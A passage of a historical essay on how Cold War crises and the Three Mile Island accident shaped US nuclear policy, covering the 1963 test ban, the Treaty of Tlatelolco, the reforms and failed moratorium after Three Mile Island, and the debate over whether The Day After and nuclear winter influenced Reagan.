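Kennedy also had to make concessions to win the support of the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty. They accepted it on condition that the government carried on a vigorous underground testing programme, kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improved its means of detecting Soviet tests. The readiness programme alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than the two-thirds majority it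 needed.

### A nuclear-free zone in Latin America

Latin American governments concluded from the crisis that one country could endanger the whole region by letting a superpower station missiles on its soil. Costa Rica had already suggested in 1958 that Latin American countries agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In September 1962, about a month before the crisis, Brazil's delegate proposed at the UN General Assembly that Latin America become a nuclear-free zone. Poland had made a similar proposal for central Europe in 1957.

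That autumn Brazil turned the suggestion into a draft resolution, with Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador as co-sponsors. Brazilian diplomats hoped it would also let Khrushchev remove his missiles without seeming to give way to Washington. Cuba attached conditions, including the return of the American base at Guantánamo Bay, and the sponsors did not press for a vote.

Mexico then took the lead. In April 1963 the presidents of Mexico and the four sponsors declared that they would work for a treaty, and the General Assembly supported the effort in November. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles ran the negotiations. In February 1967 governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, named after the district of Mexico City where they met. It forbids members to make, test or acquire nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to let another country station such weapons on their territory, a provision plainly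 written with Cuba in mind.

The crisis made a month-old suggestion urgent, but turning it into a treaty took more than four years of negotiation. Brazil lost interest after its army seized power in 1964. Neither Brazil nor Argentina was fully bound until 1994, and Cuba did not sign until 1995. All 33 countries in the region eventually joined.

### Did the crisis cause the test ban?

Khrushchev could have accepted the August 1962 text for a limited test ban as soon as the crisis ended, but he dismissed a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. He first offered inspections for a comprehensive ban, and those talks failed. The crisis therefore does much more to explain why both leaders wanted an agreement than why they chose a limited ban.

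Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the later date, July 1963, better. Mao's government accused him of cowardice over Cuba and thought the test ban was aimed at its own bomb programme. While Khrushchev hoped for a reconciliation, he had reason to avoid provoking China further, but by July 1963 that hope had almost gone. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy just as Harriman arrived. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. But Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. The quarrel was not wholly separate from the missile crisis, since his retreat over Cuba had made it worse.

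The fear that nuclear weapons would spread predated the crisis. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. As Asterisk recounts, he was drawing on a study by his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states within ten years and thought the cost of a bomb might later fall by a factor of two to five. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. These fears gave both governments a reason to want a test ban, but the two sides had held them for years without agreeing on one. American arms control officials also doubted that a test ban would do much by itself to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

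Better detection of nuclear tests mattered less than one might expect. It reduced the number of inspections Washington asked for, but the treaty the two countries signed did not cover the tests that were hard to detect. American sensors could already detect atmospheric tests, which the treaty did ban, and had picked up a Soviet one almost at once in September 1961.

Giving up the comprehensive ban made agreement possible. The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified government history, attributes the failure to reach one in 1963 to the dispute over verifying underground tests. A limited ban avoided that dispute. It also put little burden on the weapons laboratories, since the United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962 and could continue testing underground.

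The crisis probably made a test ban treaty in 1963 more likely, mainly by giving both leaders a strong reason to keep talking after each failure. It had almost no effect on the treaty's contents, which had been drafted two months before the crisis. The treaty might well have come later without the crisis, since atmospheric testing was unpopular and China and the Soviet Union were already drifting apart.

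### The arms race after Cuba

The crisis took the United States and the Soviet Union to the brink of war, but neither government gave up on deterrence. Schelling had written in 1960 that if an accident brought them that close, they might decide that deterrence had become hopelessly unstable and turn to "crash disarmament". Some Americans instead concluded that firmness worked. Brodie wrote in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a study for the US Air Force, that the crisis showed Moscow "backing down in haste when resolutely confronted".

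Many Soviet officials concluded that they had lost because they had too few missiles. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in October 1962 and more than 1,000 by the end of 1969, about as many as the United States. The crisis was only one reason for the buildup. The Soviet government was already far behind in April 1962, when it approved the R-36, one of its main new missiles. But the humiliation over Cuba made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue for settling for fewer missiles than the United States had.

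The treaty did not slow the development of warheads much either. Both countries carried out well over half of their nuclear tests after signing it. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit their arms race but helped slow the spread of the bomb by making tests more expensive. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

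The hotline and the test ban showed that Washington and Moscow could make a deal and keep it. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that the two measures became "scaffolding" for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement limiting long-range missiles, in 1972. But the non-proliferation treaty grew out of a campaign that Ireland began at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly had unanimously endorsed the idea in December 1961, ten months before the crisis.

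The limited ban did not quickly lead to the comprehensive ban that many of its supporters had hoped for. As during the moratorium, the drop in fresh fallout weakened the campaigners, and SANE and similar groups lost members and attention. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the treaty has still not come into force.

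## What did Three Mile Island change in the United States?

The 1963 test ban ended the public quarrel over fallout, but many Americans still worried about small doses of radiation. In *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2004) traces much of the later opposition to nuclear power stations to that worry. Local protests helped to stop planned reactors in New York City and on the California coast in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s there was a national movement against nuclear power. Many advocates against nuclear power were therefore already prepared when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated on 28 March 1979. The accident led to better training, new emergency plans and a private inspection body, but Congress would not halt new construction permits for even six months.

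### How the reactor overheated

The reactor, the second at the site, had been on line for only 12 weeks. In this type of plant, water under high pressure carries heat from the nuclear fuel, or core, to steam generators.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but the fuel kept giving off heat.
2. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have done. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.
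3. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. That level was rising, which made them think the system was too full, and they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
4. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted. The metal casing of the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen.

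More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The leak lasted more than two hours.

The containment building held almost all of the radioactive material. According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, of which less than 20 curies escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. Federal investigators estimated deaths the way Linus Pauling had for fallout, by multiplying a tiny risk by the number of people exposed. One of their estimates was 0.7 extra cancer deaths in a population in which about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway.

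### The evacuation and the hydrogen bubble

On Friday 30 March, two days into the accident, NRC officials misread a planned release of gas and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then began to worry that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode if enough oxygen collected in it. On Sunday the other four commissioners informally agreed to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles. By the time they reached Hendrie at the plant, outside experts had persuaded him that the large amount of hydrogen would keep free oxygen from forming, and he talked his colleagues out of recommending an evacuation. Walker calls the scare "a stunning miscalculation". President Carter toured the control room that afternoon.

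The public had no good way to judge the damage or its health effects. An oil spill leaves dead birds on a beach, but the damage at Three Mile Island was inside a sealed steel vessel. In October 1979 federal investigators cited an estimate that a few tons of fuel at most had turned liquid. Workers removed the top of the vessel in 1984, and researchers eventually established that about half the core had melted. Most studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident, though the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues disputed this in 1997, arguing that some residents had received much higher doses than the official figures showed.

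*The China Syndrome*, a thriller that opened in more than 600 cinemas 12 days before the accident, gave people an image of what a reactor accident might look like. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near accident at a Californian reactor. A physicist tells her that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. The industry had already sent information packs to newsrooms to rebut the film. The film is a symbol in Kingdon's sense, and it probably made the hydrogen scare more frightening. But it contained no policy proposal and is hard to connect with any particular reform.

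### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported on 30 October. It acknowledged that the operators had turned a small fault into a serious accident, but put much of the blame on poor training, confusing instructions and a badly designed control room. The NRC and the industry had spent years studying sudden breaks in large pipes, which automatic equipment would have to handle. They had paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly enough for operators to intervene and make mistakes.

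The commission also found that several people had given warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also wrongly cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote 13 months before Three Mile Island that the same mistake at another plant could cause a very serious accident. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had seen similar dangers, but nobody sent new instructions to the operators.

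The commissioners disagreed about what the accident meant. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer, thought it showed that the safety equipment worked, since the building had contained the radioactive material despite the operators' errors. Russell Peterson, the president of the National Audubon Society, expected human failings and complicated machinery to cause "a much more serious accident somewhere, sometime". The evidence could support both views. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, asked why any electricity company that wanted a reactor could have one, when this reactor's owner had plainly not been competent to run it.

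The commission's boldest recommendation was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power.

### New rules from old recommendations

The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. That May it combined the recommendations of the inquiries into an action plan, which covered operator training and testing, control rooms, instruments, small leaks and emergency planning.

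Emergency planning had been especially weak. The NRC required plans only for a "low population zone" around each reactor, which at Three Mile Island extended two miles. No town within five miles had a plan, yet during the accident officials discussed evacuating people up to 20 miles away. In December 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had already proposed preparing to evacuate or shelter people within about ten miles, and to control contaminated food and water within about 50. The NRC adopted both distances in an August 1980 rule that also required warning systems and regular exercises. Congress's auditors had also been studying the problem before the accident, and published a critical report two days after it began. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which took over the review of state and local plans, opened on 1 April 1979 under a reorganisation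 Carter had proposed the year before.

Other reforms also drew on work from before the accident. Congress had authorised resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, in 1977, and after the accident the NRC expanded the programme to at least two for each site. A federal study of 1975 had found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could be just as damaging, but the NRC had not used it systematically to review designs. After the accident the NRC opened an office to look for patterns in mishaps at working reactors. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose warning had gone unheeded.

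The accident helped specialists inside or close to the government far more than it helped the anti-nuclear movement. These specialists had already identified many of the faults and proposed some of the remedies, but their superiors had seen no urgent need to act. The Kemeny Commission thought that years of operation without harm to the public had turned the belief that reactors were safe enough into a conviction.

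The emergency rule gave opponents an unexpected way to fight a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area around the Shoreham reactor in time, and refused to take part in planning. The company finished the plant but never ran it commercially. The NRC later changed the rule so that a company could submit its own plan if local officials would not cooperate.

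### The industry's own inspectors

Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. There seems to have been no detailed plan for such a body before the accident, but the companies did not need anyone else's consent to create it. They also had a strong motive, because another accident at one badly run plant could lead to new restrictions on all of them.

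*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. A team that included engineers and managers on loan from other companies spent about two weeks at a plant. They watched operators, examined maintenance and compared the plant with the best practice they knew. The company received a confidential report and a grade. INPO also disclosed the grades at a private annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a poorly rated company had to face other executives whose companies would suffer if his reactor failed.

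Insurance added to the pressure. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.9 billion if the reactor could be repaired, well over half of it for buying electricity elsewhere. The companies created a mutual insurer to cover this kind of loss. It required its members to belong to INPO and later considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade could cost a company money.

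Secrecy helped companies speak frankly, but it also kept the public from knowing which plants were bad. Peer pressure could also be slow. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut it down. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its management. By that time, Chernobyl had prompted reactor operators in other countries to plan a similar association.

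### Why Congress rejected a moratorium

The antinuclear movement was well prepared by 1979. The Sierra Club, which had about 140,000 members, had called for a moratorium in 1974. The Union of Concerned Scientists had only two or three hundred members, but it had technical experts and an alliance with Ralph Nader, the country's best-known consumer advocate. In 1976, campaigners had put proposals to restrict nuclear power on the ballot in seven states, and lost every vote.

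At first the accident seemed to have made limits on new nuclear plants more likely. In May the House Interior Committee approved a six-month halt to construction permits, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. A press report, *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*, quoted the Speaker of the House, Thomas O'Neill, as saying he would be "very surprised if it didn't pass", but it failed by 119 votes.

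| 1979 vote | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 18 June | No operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan | 147 | 235 |
| Senate, 17 July | Six-month halt to construction permits | 35 | 57 |
| House, late in the year | NRC to report which reactors met which safety rules | 217 | 161 |
| House, 29 November | Six-month halt to construction permits | 135 | 254 |

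The figures come from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scored members of Congress on these votes, in *Emergency Evacuation Plans for Nuclear Plants*, *1979 Scorecard Vote*, *Nuclear Reactor Safety* and *Nuclear Construction Moratorium*.

Markey's amendment was largely symbolic by the time the House voted. The NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits, and its proposed halt would have affected eight planned reactors at most. Carter opposed the amendment. The revolution in Iran had cut oil supplies that year, and drivers had queued for petrol all summer, which made it a bad time to argue against nuclear power. The public was also less hostile to nuclear power than the campaigners were. One survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than favoured it, but most did not want to close the existing ones.

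The Kemeny Commission fell one vote short of recommending a halt to permits until Congress and the President had considered its report, with six members in favor, four against and two abstaining. The recommendation would have given Markey's moratorium more authority, though hardly enough to change 60 votes in the House.

Congress was more willing to accept the less drastic measures. In 1980, a year after the House rejected the evacuation amendment, Congress passed a law that made adequate emergency plans a condition for new operating licences. Unlike the amendment, the law allowed a company's plan to replace a missing state or local one.

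### How the image of nuclear power had already changed

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), place the turning point for nuclear power well before the Three Mile Island accident. They use the term "policy monopoly" for a small set of institutions that controls an issue, supported by a favourable public image. For nuclear power, these institutions were the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. As long as most people associated reactors with progress and cheap electricity, outsiders had little reason to interfere.

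That image had once been strong. In a 1956 poll that Walker cites, 69 per cent of people said they would not fear a nuclear plant in their community. In the late 1960s the press began to give more space to accidents, radiation and waste heat in rivers. Opponents found they could take their case to courts, state officials and other congressional committees. Each new dispute produced more critical coverage, which encouraged more institutions to get involved. In 1971 a federal court told the Atomic Energy Commission to take its environmental duties seriously. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

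On this account, the accident confirmed a change that had already taken place. The account also helps explain why the antinuclear movement could do so much damage to the industry and still lose in Congress. A few lawyers could delay a reactor in court or at a licensing hearing without having to win over a majority.

Birkland found that only 17 per cent of congressional testimony on nuclear power concerned a particular event. According to Mowl's (2005) summary in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, Birkland thought the Three Mile Island accident became a rallying cry for an existing movement but had no real effect on policy. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident forced officials and companies to adopt strict new safety standards. Mowl's summary fits the failed moratorium, but the emergency rule and INPO are hard to explain without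 the accident.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

Orders for new reactors in the United States had already collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. American companies ordered none for almost thirty years after 1978, and many people blame the accident for this.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 | 2 |
| 1966–68 | 68 | 23 |
| 1971–73 | 106 | 35 |
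| 1975–78 | 11 | 3 |
| 1979 and the next quarter-century | 0 | 0 |

The figures up to 1978 are Walker's. He attributes the collapse mainly to the energy crisis that began in 1973. Higher fuel prices drained the companies' cash, inflation raised the cost of borrowing, and a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Reactors suffered more than coal plants because they cost more to build. By late 1975, companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors. In 1973 the government forecast more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but by 1978 it forecast between 200 and 500. *Business Week* warned in March 1978, a year before the accident, that the industry might collapse altogether within a decade.

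Cancellations followed a similar pattern. Companies cancelled dozens of reactors between 1974 and 1978 and dozens more over the next five years, with the most in 1982. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

Construction costs were also rising before the accident. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the cost of new nuclear capacity had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, after adjusting for inflation. Early prices had been misleadingly low. In 1963 General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, to win customers. Shoreham, finished during the period covered by Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*, took 12 years and cost $4.2 billion. Per unit of capacity, that was about forty times the price of Oyster Creek, while prices in general had risen about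 three and a half times.

The accident made matters worse for reactors under construction. Companies had to redesign equipment and retrain staff while paying high interest on unfinished plants. Investors had also seen a new reactor become worthless in a morning and bring its owner close to bankruptcy, even though the measured release of radiation was tiny. The accident probably caused some of the later cancellations, but nobody can say how many, because interest rates and weak demand for electricity were also pushing companies to cancel.

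Companies continued to build reactors after the accident. When the Kemeny Commission reported, 72 reactors were operating and another 92 had construction permits. Companies completed about half of the 92, and by 1990 the country had about 110 working reactors.

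## Did The Day After and nuclear winter turn Reagan toward arms reduction?

*Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) traces *The Day After* to Brandon Stoddard, the head of ABC's film division, who got the idea for a film about nuclear war from seeing the reactor thriller *The China Syndrome* in 1979. ABC broadcast the film on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million Americans. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told the public that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan, who had opposed earlier arms control agreements, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles.

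Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The order of events supports the claim about rhetoric better than the one about policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own, the "zero option" |
| April–May 1982 | He says that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and proposes cutting long-range missile warheads by about a third |
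| 12 June 1982 | Hundreds of thousands of people march in New York, many of them for a freeze on nuclear weapons |
| February 1983 | Reagan privately meets the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin |
| March 1983 | He calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard |
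| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* at Camp David |
| 30–31 October 1983 | Sagan presents nuclear winter, and the Senate sets aside a freeze proposal |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds its Able Archer exercise |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on missiles in Europe as the first new American ones arrive |
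| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but reach no agreement |
| 8 December 1987 | They sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

Reagan had been proposing arms reductions for almost two years when he saw *The Day After*. In the winter of 1983–84, he changed how he talked about the Soviet Union and became more eager to meet its leaders.

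### The freeze proposal

The best-prepared advocates of the early 1980s wanted a halt to the arms race rather than reductions. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in December 1979. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how she persuaded peace groups that were already campaigning for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons by itself to call for both countries to stop. She told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too.

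In her text, she asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". The proposal attracted little notice when she published it in April 1980, but drew more after voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts supported it in November.

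By 1982 the freeze was very popular. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that 77 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by age, sex, income or education. But most supporters did nothing to promote it, such as writing to Congress, joining a group or signing a petition, and they doubted that doing so would make any difference.

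Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, preserved by the National Archives as *Senate Joint Resolution 163* (1982). The White House responded by helping to write a rival resolution, sponsored by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner. According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, this version used the word "freeze" but put no limits on new weapons until both sides had agreed to cut down to equal levels. Senators could therefore support a "freeze" without stopping any American weapon. The resolution had 61 sponsors in the Senate.

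In August 1982, the House nearly adopted a nuclear freeze resolution but chose a Reagan-backed substitute by 204 votes to 202, according to Voteview's *House Vote 590* (1982). The original called for an immediate negotiated freeze, and the substitute for a freeze after sharp reductions to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reports that the White House ignored the vote until the last few days, then called or wrote to almost every wavering member.

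After Democrats gained seats in the 1982 elections, the House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was diluted and had no legal force. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported a late amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time, and the summary in Voteview's *House Vote 83* (1983) shows that submarines were left out. The next day, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but said an immediate freeze would prevent the balance of forces that was its stated aim. On 31 October the Senate set aside another Kennedy amendment by 58 votes to 40, as Voteview's *Senate Vote 317* (1983) shows. The freeze had therefore failed in the Senate before the film aired.

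### Two plans for one broadcast

Freeze groups had copies of *The Day After* by late summer and spent months preparing. According to Overpeck, they wrote guides for viewing parties, set up telephone lines with local organisers, and trained members to give interviews. One organiser suggested using the American flag to make the campaign look less unpatriotic. Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the broadcast. Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War said that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

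The administration also prepared for the broadcast. In his diary on 18 November, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda but wrote that "we're going to take it over" and use it to justify existing policy (*Diary Entry*, 1983). Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable. He said that American weapons existed to prevent one and that the President wanted fewer of them.

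No character in The Day After expresses a view on nuclear policy, and the film does not make clear who started the war. ABC had dropped a reference to the new American missiles in Europe, and the film-makers had refused the Pentagon's help because the Pentagon wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union. A frightened viewer could therefore conclude either that the arms race had to stop or that deterrence had to be stronger.

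### What the film did to its audience

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some people before the film and others after it. Views on nuclear weapons and defence hardly changed. The researchers also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. The one surprise was a small rise in support for Reagan.

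A survey with a longer interval found more changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people in their homes two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and considered survival less likely, and fewer wanted to survive. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take some. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, which suggests that the controversy caused some of them. It also makes the film's own effect hard to isolate, because other news during those weeks could have affected both groups.

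For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. They found that the film had little direct effect on opinions about defence policy but some indirect effects through the news coverage surrounding it.

These results are compatible because feelings about nuclear war can change a lot without changing opinions about weapons. Support for the freeze was already so high that few people were left to persuade. The campaign needed Senate votes, and a film that left viewers more worried and less confident was unlikely to win them. Powell (2023) adds in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that the public's expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

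### How nuclear winter works

Sagan had begun thinking about dust in 1971, when the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars during a planet-wide storm. The dust warmed the upper air and cooled the ground by blocking sunlight. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could cut midday sunlight by a factor of between two and more than a hundred. Sagan and four colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, then worked out what this would do to the temperature:

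1. They assumed a war. Their main case used 5,000 megatons of explosives on cities, industry and military targets.
2. They estimated the smoke, about 225 million tonnes in the main case, from how much would burn and how sooty the fires would be.
3. They calculated the loss of sunlight. Each layer of smoke removes the same share of the light that reaches it, so if one layer lets through a third, three let through only about 4 per cent. In the main case a few per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground.
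4. They calculated how far the land would cool, using a model of a single column of air. The answer was about −25°C within weeks, cold enough to kill crops in summer.

Smoke that rises above the weather can stay there for months or years because no rain washes it out. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which lifts them higher. In another TTAPS case, a war of only 100 megatons produced nearly as much cooling because all the bombs fell on cities, where there was the most to burn. Sagan concluded that a country might ruin itself by attacking, even if nobody fired back. That winter he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals below the level that could trigger nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

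The nuclear winter announcement was as carefully planned as the freeze groups' viewing parties. Scientists reviewed the results privately in April 1983, and Sagan's team hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. On 30 October, Sagan published an article in *Parade*, the magazine that had campaigned for the Moscow hotline. A conference with a satellite link to Soviet scientists opened the next day. The paper did not appear in *Science* until late December. Powell points out that Sagan, after frightening his readers, asked them only to send letters to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

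### The scientific dispute

Edward Teller, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb and against the test ban, called Sagan a "propagandizer". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that Teller thought there was too much uncertainty to know whether cooling would occur, not that it was impossible. He had a point about the early figures. The single-column model left out oceans, which hold heat, and winds, which spread smoke unevenly. Three-dimensional models in the mid-1980s gave summer cooling of perhaps 10 to 15 degrees in the middle latitudes, down from more than 30. That much cooling could still destroy harvests across much of the northern hemisphere.

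University scientists and civilian agencies still mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons helps explain this disagreement. He may be right, but knowing the laboratories' motives doesn't settle whether the smoke would rise.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence for Congress without running new models. It criticised older studies for assuming that tens of thousands of warheads or whole arsenals would be used, and proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much modern cities would burn, how sooty the smoke would be and how much of it would be removed by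 rain as it rose.

Current studies often begin after these uncertain steps. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, uses 5 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia. Brian Toon, one of Sagan's original co-authors, suggests in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social collapse could kill up to ten times as many. He considers the second figure much harder to calculate. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Mian (2026) notes that this will be the UN's first study of nuclear war since the 1980s.

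Reagan took notice of nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, he compared it to the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption, and said that a nuclear war might have no winner. But the next month the Pentagon told Congress that the theory strengthened the case for deterrence and SDI. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues. His statement is better evidence of influence than anything Reagan said, though it came many years later.

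### The film and the war plan

*The Day After* turned Reagan toward arms reduction only if he reacted strongly to it, changed his mind because of it, and changed policy as a result. His strong reaction is well documented. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called the film "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed".

The same entry gives little support to the second. Reagan wrote that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", and he had held both views for years. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The new missiles went to Europe on schedule, and Reagan wanted faster work on SDI. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part in his agreements with Gorbachev, but Meyer later called the telegram a myth.

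The film may still have worked together with an official briefing on the plan for nuclear war, which Reagan attended on 18 November and called "a most sobering experience". The military had spent two years on it at his request. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film, the briefing and the Able Archer exercise together made nuclear war feel real to him. No document can show how much each contributed, but Fischer's dates rule out Gorbachev as the cause of Reagan's change of tone, because he took power fourteen months after the January 1984 speech.

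### Able Archer and Soviet fear

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. It took place in a tense autumn, about six weeks after a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Some Soviet officers feared that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

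How frightened the Soviet leaders were remains disputed. American intelligence judged in 1984 that they had not expected an attack, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact records, doubts that the leaders were seriously frightened.

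Reagan could have been moved by a report of Soviet fear even if the report was exaggerated. Britain passed on warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, but mostly after the Able Archer exercise had ended. In his diary on 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan called the Soviet leaders "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, but he did not mention Able Archer. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of Americans. Soviet fear is therefore a plausible cause of his new tone, whether he learned of it from Able Archer or elsewhere.

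### Plans and beliefs from before the film

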